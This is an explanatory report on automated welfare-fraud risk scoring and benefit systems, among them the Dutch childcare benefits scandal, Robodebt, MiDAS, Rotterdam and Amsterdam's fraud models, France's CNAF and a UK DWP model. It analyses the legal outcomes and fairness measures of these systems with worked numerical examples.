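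In 2013 the service began using a model that scored new and changed claims from 0 to 1. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims, using a few dozen features such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Each month staff manually reviewed the highest-scoring claims. A review could delay payment and usually led to a request for documents. The reviewers could not see which features had raised a score.

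One of the features was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority obtained eight of the model's scorecards, which list the points for each answer. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers on nationality differed by nine points. The head of the benefits division testified that not being Dutch raised the risk score. The service removed the feature in October 2018, saying it no longer helped to predict errors. The service said the feature dated from 2013, but the authority could confirm its use only from March 2016 because the service had kept no earlier records of the model's training.

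The authority found three unlawful uses of nationality. The service had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. It had also used applicants' nationality in the risk model and in its search for organised fraud, and the authority found both uses discriminatory. In a note published on berthub.eu, the finance ministry stresses that the authority found discrimination, not racial discrimination or ethnic profiling.

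The authority could find the model discriminatory without statistics because the service treated people differently by nationality without the objective justification this requires. The service lacked a justification partly because it could have used less intrusive data. Foreign parents qualify for the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no feature for lawful residence.

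As part of the search for fraud, an official asked in 2013 for a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to spot sudden increases. The authority could not establish how long these counts continued because the employee who received them had deleted the files, citing privacy law. In two investigations, staff requested a list of every applicant with a particular nationality.

The state secretary for finance accepted the findings as very serious and apologised in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) restated the three violations in a November 2021 document. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to the trade publication Computable.

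The government later compared the people the model had selected with everyone receiving the benefits. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter from the state secretary, reports that staff reviewed about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019 after the model selected them. This total includes people who claimed rent benefit, which the model also scored. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected.

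According to the letter, nationality alone could never trigger a review, and most of those selected would probably have been in the highest-risk group even if one of their features had been different. That suggests nationality changed the outcome mainly for people near the cut-off. But the analysis also found a second feature linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the service had included to estimate how long the person had lived in the country. Deleting the nationality field would have left this second feature in place.

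The letter also corrected what the government had told parliament four months earlier. Officials had passed the risk scores to a team that screened reports of abuse and could share the scores with fraud investigators.

Until the end of 2019, staff also applied the benefit rules very strictly once they had opened a case. They could stop the benefit and reclaim it if a document was missing or if a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid. For example, if a parent received €12,000 for a year of childcare but paid only €1,800 of a €2,000 contribution, the service could demand the whole €12,000 back. This rule was just as harsh for Dutch citizens, many of whom were among the victims. The affair therefore combined discrimination in choosing whom to check with harsh treatment of anyone who failed the check.

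### Compensation in 2026

More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a February 2026 letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every parent recognised as a victim received at least €30,000. In answers to the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), the government said that about 60% had received exactly that amount and the rest more, with an average of about €40,400. It had paid out just over €1.7 billion by then, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. This estimate excludes anyone who never applied, and it does not show how many of the recognised parents the model had selected.

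Parents with larger losses can claim additional damages, but these claims are moving slowly. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In October it told parliament that this target was under pressure, in a letter that 1848.nl published as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675.

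The state may also owe money to the victims' children. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, have put questions to the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. It used no prediction and no information about anyone's background. Claimants reported their pay every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's pay, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. From 2015 the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as a person's pay in each fortnight.

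A hypothetical casual worker earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims benefits for the other half. In this example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The worker's annual pay is A$15,600, which averages A$600 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
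| Actual pay | A$1,200 | A$0 |
| Pay after averaging | A$600 | A$600 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | Not counted | A$250 |

The system would calculate that the worker had received A$250 too much in each of 13 fortnights and would raise a debt of A$3,250, although the worker had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. It would raise no debt against someone who earned A$600 and received A$250 in benefits every fortnight. The error therefore affected people with irregular earnings, such as casual and seasonal workers and students with holiday jobs.

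The agency then left it to claimants to disprove the debt, often with payslips from several years earlier. People who had lost touch with an old employer or were too ill to search for records were least able to do this. If claimants did not reply, the agency could recover the money from their benefits or tax refunds.

In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a former student, was invalid, because averaged income could not prove that she had been overpaid. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further A$112 million.

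In 2022, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, began investigating how an unlawful scheme had lasted more than four years, which that settlement had not explained. The commission could summon witnesses and documents. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal to cabinet omitted this advice. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

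The claimants' lawyers reopened the class action, arguing that the commission's documents showed officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

None of these proceedings established, or needed to establish, bias against a protected group. Robodebt applied the same assumption to everyone, but it was roughly true only for people with steady jobs. Nobody could defend it as a trade-off between measures of fairness, because the agency could have checked a claimant's actual fortnightly pay.

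### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with earnings and also accused people of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013 and compared claims with employers' quarterly reports. It could spread a quarter's pay evenly across the weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter appeared to have been earning while claiming benefits.

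When the figures disagreed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could find that they had committed fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment. A person accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

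The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed past findings. In a first batch of 22,427, staff reversed about 93%. The completed review found that 85% of the 40,195 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which an employee had taken some part.

Only 15% of the automated findings were therefore correct. The review covered only people whom the agency had accused, so it cannot show whether honest claimants in some groups were accused more often than those in others.

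Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the agency had taken, and other claimants sued the state in 2015. They argued that it had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The agency replied that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the date the agency took their money, not from its earlier notice of a fraud finding. In 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people may sue the state for damages when it violates their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state settled later that year for $20 million.

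This ruling helps people harmed by an automated system, because they do not have to prove that it treated their group worse. For the same reason, the litigation produced no evidence about bias by race or disability. It established a general failure, which was probably worst for people who had moved house, had no internet connection or could not follow an official letter in English.

### SyRI and the right to privacy

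Another Dutch system, SyRI, was struck down in court because the government would not reveal how it worked. SyRI let agencies combine records such as those on work, debts, housing and benefits, and then flagged addresses or people for possible fraud. The government used it in poor neighbourhoods. The government did not publish the risk model, arguing that publication would help people cheat, and did not tell people when the system had flagged them.

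A coalition of civil society groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may intrude on private life to prevent fraud, but it must balance the two fairly. The judges held that the law had too few safeguards and was not transparent enough for anyone to check this balance. The government did not appeal.

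The judges were also concerned that a system used only in poor areas might link fraud with low income or a migrant background. They did not find that SyRI discriminated, and they could not have tested this without access to the model. This secrecy might have defeated a discrimination claim by depriving the claimants of evidence, but it counted against the government on the privacy claim. The ruling ended SyRI, but Dutch cities and the national student finance agency continued to use their own risk-scoring methods to choose whom to check.

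### South Africa's automated grant checks

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month (about US$23). To decide whether applicants are poor enough to qualify, the social security agency compares their details with government databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records, and has banks check for money coming into the applicants' accounts.

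In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found much of this process unconstitutional. The judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes regulations of April 2022 that had made applications online-only and let the bank check prevail when the sources disagreed. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. The income limit at the time of the case was R624 a month, so an applicant whose sister sent R700 to buy medicine for their grandmother could lose the grant.

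The court struck down the rules that authorised the bank and database checks, as well as the requirement to apply online. According to *Breaking barriers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken, the court also criticised outdated databases and required the government to let people submit new evidence when they appeal. The government's lawyers had conceded that the appeals process was too narrow.

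Applications fell from more than 15.8 million to about 8.1 million between March and April 2022, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69% in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied, not because the agency rejected a larger share. The online-only rule may have kept many people away. But the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have discouraged others, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures.

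*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the two organisations that brought the case put wrongful exclusions caused by the databases at 33% and the share of appeals that the government rejects at 99%. Such a high rejection rate would be reasonable if the first decisions were nearly always right. But if a third of 1,000 people who appealed had been wrongly refused, about 330 should win, and only 10 would. An appeal that rechecks the same data and accepts no new evidence will usually repeat the original mistake.

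The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The judges asked whether it was fair to make people apply online if they could not afford a phone. The Treasury answered that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order, so the old rules can remain in use until the court rules.

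The South African case was about poverty and access to technology, and the claimants did not have to show that the checks disadvantaged a racial group. They could rely on the right to social assistance in South Africa's constitution, which covers people who cannot support themselves and has no equivalent in the US federal constitution.

### Anti-discrimination and AI law in December 2026

The Dutch authority could act against the childcare score because the score openly used nationality. Most health care and welfare systems leave out protected traits, so legal challenges usually have to start from the systems' effects. In the United States, such challenges, known as disparate impact claims, have become much harder. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity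 Commission closed its pending disparate impact complaints that September. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December, and the education and health departments later did the same.

Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over a hiring tool. Patients and benefit claimants are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate impact regulations. That left enforcement to the agencies that have now abandoned it. States can still apply their own tests, as New York's officials did when they wrote to UnitedHealth about its hospital score.

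A separate federal rule covers software in health care. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. Since 1 May 2025 it has required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025 but left these requirements in place.

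The duty to look for problems depends on a tool's inputs, which limits its value. A hospital could review how the score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex, and still miss the racial bias that came from its label. The rule also bans discrimination through such tools whatever their inputs, but it is uncertain how far the health department will apply this ban to tools that discriminate only in their effects, now that it has dropped disparate impact under Title VI.

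European law forbids indirect discrimination, and the EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has proved harm. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Developers of these systems will have to examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using one.

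The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones this to 2 December 2027. Under the original Act, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance. The Act's ban on social scoring, which covers some ways of treating people badly because of their behaviour or personal characteristics, has applied since February 2025.

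The Act may not cover every system like those in these cases. An agency could argue that a model that only selects claims for checking, as the Dutch childcare score did, is not high-risk because it does not decide who qualifies. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which would probably exempt a formula that divides a year's pay by 26.

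## Welfare fraud scores reconstructed from disclosed code and data

Freedom-of-information laws have let journalists examine some fraud scores without suing. If an agency hands over its trained model, reporters can run it themselves and see who gets a high score. To learn whether the model flagged the right people, they also need the results of the investigations that followed, which agencies are much less willing to release.

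Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 requests for such material to public bodies in a dozen countries. Rotterdam gave the fullest answer. It first released the source code, a list of the model's features, performance reports and a handbook for its data scientists, then released the model itself when it faced possible court action. It refused to provide the training data and sent charts summarising each feature instead. But the file containing the charts also held the underlying records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the reporters to delete the data. They decided to keep it until after publication, arguing that the analysis was in the public interest.

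### How Rotterdam ranked people on welfare

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1 and used the scores to rank them. People in the top tenth could be investigated, and the city selected about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, but investigators visited others at home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article that Lighthouse produced with the magazine WIRED, describes a visit in which investigators went through a mother's laundry, counted toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

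The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. The model was a gradient boosting machine that combined 500 small decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data and produced a number. The learning program built the trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier ones, and the model combined their numbers into a score. Because the result of one test determined which test came next, being a woman could raise one person's score a lot and hardly affect another's.

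The model used 315 features, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. About 20 concerned language, and another 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as whether someone could influence other people. For general comments, the model registered only whether a caseworker had written anything, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used to calculate a fraud score.

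The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half had broken a rule, compared with 21% of people whom the city investigated at random. The label did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. The data included 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. The model therefore had very few cases from which to learn about young people, yet age was its most important feature, and being young raised a person's score.

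The city had picked some people for investigation at random, some after anonymous tips and others through themed checks, such as checking every man in one postcode. Mixing these methods can bias a model. Suppose 20% of both men and women break a rule, but the city checks men at random and women only after tips, which are right 60% of the time. Women in the training data will then appear three times as likely as men to have broken the rule. The city would not tell the reporters how it had selected the people in the data, so outsiders cannot know whether this happened.

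### Changing one trait in Rotterdam

Lighthouse Reports ran two kinds of test. In the first, it compared the scores of groups of real people in the training data, such as women and men, and counted how many in each group scored in the top tenth. In the second, it made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone to female in one and male in the other, and scored both. This isolates the effect of the trait, as altering patient notes does in tests of language models.

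Female copies were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as otherwise identical male copies. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made them 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. Real parents were about twice as likely to be flagged as people without children, but giving everyone one child raised the share scoring above the cut-off to only 9% more than expected. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from traits that tend to accompany having children, such as a past relationship.

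WIRED and Lighthouse also took the profile of a typical 30-year-old man and changed a few details at a time. On their list, a higher number means more risk, and everyone above 27,000 is in the top tenth.

| Change to the profile | Places moved | Position on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man of 30, born in Rotterdam | | 16,815 |
| Made female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Given two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
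| Made single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Given trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Another set of changes turned the same man into an Arabic-speaking migrant without Dutch who shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and whose caseworker doubted he would find work. That took him to 28,746. These jumps look larger than the underlying differences in score. Changing only gender moved the average score by just under 0.02, but if many people have nearly the same score, a small rise can move someone past thousands of them. The size of each jump might also depend on the order of the changes, because the trees combine traits.

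Combinations of traits had the largest effect. When Lighthouse gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the cut-off, over five times the share for the profile of a single Dutch man. Some of the resulting profiles were implausible, such as a person over 60 with a small child, but tests on synthetic data mostly gave similar results.

Lighthouse never received the outcomes of the investigations, so it could not calculate precision or false positive rates. It found that being female or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score, but could not determine whether those groups broke the rules more often. The legal objection to using language may apply either way, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin.

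The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, reviewed the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, because if random checks find a broken rule in 21% of cases, a 50% improvement would raise that to about 32%. But about two out of three investigations would still find nothing, which is a poor result for searches of people's homes.

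### What the city did about it

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. The city never ran a check for over-represented groups that was included in its code, although it did run comparable checks. It changed the selection of features four times, then stopped using the model in 2021 after concluding that it could not remove the bias. The Pulitzer Center reports that outside auditors had also complained that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. In 2021, Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, had insisted there was no bias in the model's input or output. Accenture said only that it had delivered a "startup model" and handed it over when its contract ended.

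The system had been out of use for more than a year by the time of the 2023 investigation, although some later accounts credit the investigation with ending it. The city was working on a replacement and declined to share the details.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have spotted the bias before it used the model, just by reading the list of features against the history of Dutch welfare policy. They trace the features on motherhood and past partners to old ideas about which families deserve support. A reader of the list could certainly have asked why a fraud score needed someone's romantic history. But the list could not have shown how large the effects were, or even their direction in every case. Turkish speakers, for example, were under-represented among the people with high scores.

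### France, Sweden and Denmark

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores people on a much larger scale. It calculates more than 13 million scores a month from data on 32 million people, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. Low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits all raised the score. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias.

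In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more joined in January 2026. They argue, among other things, that targeting single-parent families amounts to direct discrimination by sex. Since the score affects women through their family situation, indirect discrimination looks easier to prove.

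The plaintiffs report that France's public ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, confirmed serious discrimination in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025. They also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, they say, recognised discriminatory effects. But in October 2025, CNAF's ethics committee discussed results meant to support the claim that there was no direct discrimination against certain groups, according to minutes from CNAF (2025).

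CNAF replaced the model in January 2026 and, for the first time, published the code of the version it was using. The new model looks for households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. CNAF says in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) that it left out nationality, gender, address, past checks and data on how people use their online accounts. It kept households' economic situation, which it considers unavoidable.

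The model is a logistic regression, in which each feature x has a fixed weight b:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted chance of an overpayment. If a yes-or-no feature had a weight of 0.7, having that feature would double the predicted odds, because e^0.7 is about 2. Anyone with the published weights can therefore work out what raises a score, without the testing that Rotterdam's 500-tree model required.

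The model still uses sensitive information. One version, with 17 features, covers periods before France began prefilling income declarations in March 2025, and another, with 11, covers later periods. Both use how often a person has moved on and off the minimum income benefit and whether a guardianship body manages their file. The guardianship feature is likely to pick out people with serious disabilities.

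CNAF targets overpayments because claimants or staff eventually fix about 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. In 2024, staff examined documents or met the claimant in 2.5 million checks, and the model selected about 160,000 of these, or 6.5%. The agency stresses that the model selected fewer than 1% of all 31.5 million checks that year, but most of those were automatic comparisons of data.

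A working group of the ethics committee has discussed random checks as an alternative. According to notes from November 2025 (CNAF, 2025), the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to give up targeting models, and CNAF would find it hard to avoid this debate.

The published code does not settle the court case, which concerns the previous model. In a February filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) said it had asked for the earlier code on 28 January and had not received a reply. The plaintiffs expected a public hearing in spring 2026. Even with both sets of code, they would need the results of past checks to compare error rates.

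Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, pays a benefit to parents who stay at home with a sick child, and it used machine learning to choose which claims to investigate. The agency would not explain how the model worked, so in 2024 reporters from Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data from a government inspectorate. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, after Sweden's data protection authority began an inquiry.

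Amnesty International had less access to code and data in Denmark. It conducted 34 interviews with officials, researchers, journalists and people affected, ran two focus groups, and obtained partly redacted design documents for some fraud models used by the welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark. One model screens people who claim benefits as single for "atypical" living arrangements, and another scores claimants' ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's account of the project, explains that the agency refused full access to code and data and turned down a joint audit. The agency said that it held no demographic data on the people it scored and that it overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Amnesty could therefore identify worrying features but not measure their effect. The Danish authorities dispute parts of its findings.

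### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid another scandal like the childcare benefits affair. The model would take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which caseworkers choose the ones to send to investigators. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a higher share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

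The city used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature added to a score. Its 15 features included a person's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model could still learn the habits of the staff who carried them out.

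Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that objections from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop age and several other features. The council still called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

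When Lighthouse asked for the model in 2023, the city sent everything it could. Privacy law barred it from releasing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the reporters received the totals. To Lighthouse's knowledge, this was the first arrangement of its kind (*The Limits of Ethical AI*). It required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results. But it gave the reporters counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group, which Rotterdam had withheld.

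| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, of everyone) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, of those with nothing to investigate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags, of all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

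The size of the disparity, like its direction, depends on the measure. The city calculated wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group, and by that measure non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. They were 1.7 times as likely when only applicants who had done nothing wrong are counted, which is the relevant figure for those applicants.

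These percentages are not a reliable guide to the risk facing an ordinary applicant. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of people with nothing to investigate, which was 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group. The other 47% and 60% did warrant investigation. That resembles the training data, in which more than half the cases were positive, but in normal practice caseworkers flagged only about 7%. If most of the blameless people in the table had looked suspicious enough to prompt an investigation, a typical honest applicant would have had a lower chance of being flagged than these percentages.

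### Reweighting the training data

The city decided that the first model was too biased to use. Besides the gap in the table, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the nationality gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. The city could then use these weights:

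| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, problem found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, problem found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no problem | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group has a problem, so nationality no longer helps predict one. The model is then less likely to rely on features that stand in for nationality. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

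On the test data, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and the city's tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

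Lighthouse concludes that such trade-offs are inevitable, and that reducing one gap will always widen another when the groups differ in how often they warrant investigation. This goes too far. The impossibility result rules out exact equality on every measure, but several gaps can still shrink together. Suppose a better model correctly flagged 300 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 400 of every 1,000 non-Dutch ones, and wrongly flagged 100 in each group. With the same shares of blameless people as in the real data, every gap would be smaller:

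| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 5.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Amsterdam's reweighting narrowed one gap and widened another, but that result came from using this method on this data. Making a model fairer to migrants does not have to make it less fair to parents, and a city that believes it does might stop looking for a more accurate model.

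### The pilot and its reversed biases

In the summer of 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. A flag could now lead to a real investigation, although the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register describes a first check by an enforcement employee and a final decision by someone else. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The first model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often.

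Chance could account for part of this. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of about 22%. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear in roughly one pilot in seven. The real numbers may make chance a less likely explanation, and chance is less convincing for two reversals than for one, but the pilot lasted only one summer.

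The applicants had also changed. Reweighting balanced the nationalities among people the city had investigated in the past, but this did not guarantee the same balance among everyone who applied in 2023. Gender balance was not guaranteed either, and the city had not tried to correct for it.

Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the excess of flags. A model that learns from data in which half the cases are positive will give scores that are too high where positive cases are rare. If the true share among live applicants were 7%, and nothing else differed, the odds behind a score of 0.56 would be

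(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9%. An applicant whom the model seemed to rate as more likely than not to need investigation would in fact be very unlikely to need it. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. That would also have changed the gaps between groups, though nobody can tell in which direction without the scores.

A fourth possibility is that city staff were inconsistent in deciding which flags were wrong. They judged both the reweighted model's flags and the caseworkers' flags, and in both cases the errors fell on women and Dutch nationals. If staff found fault more readily with men and non-Dutch applicants, fewer of the flags on those groups would count as mistakes. The changed population and the low threshold are better-supported explanations, because the mismatch between the training data and ordinary applications is documented.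 None of the four explanations has been tested separately.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

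Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

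## Disparities measured in government records

Some agencies have used their own records to compare how their systems select people from different groups, and others have let researchers do so. These records cover far more people than a newsroom or a court can usually study. But a selection may be recorded as correct only because an official agreed with it, and agencies often do not know who belongs to a protected group.

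### Britain's model for advance payments

People who claim Universal Credit usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, and can ask for an advance to cover the gap. In the year to March 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. Its fraud model for these requests was the only machine learning model it used at scale. In July 2025, DWP published an assessment of how the model affected different groups over the same 12 months, counting at most one request per claimant.

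For each group, the table gives the department's referral ratio (how often the model referred the group's requests to an employee) and correct-referral ratio (precision). The last column adds an estimate of the share of each group's requests that were wrongly referred. It assumes that 30% of referrals in the comparison group were correct, because the assessment does not give the real figure.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Wrong referrals, relative to comparison group |
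|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.0 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

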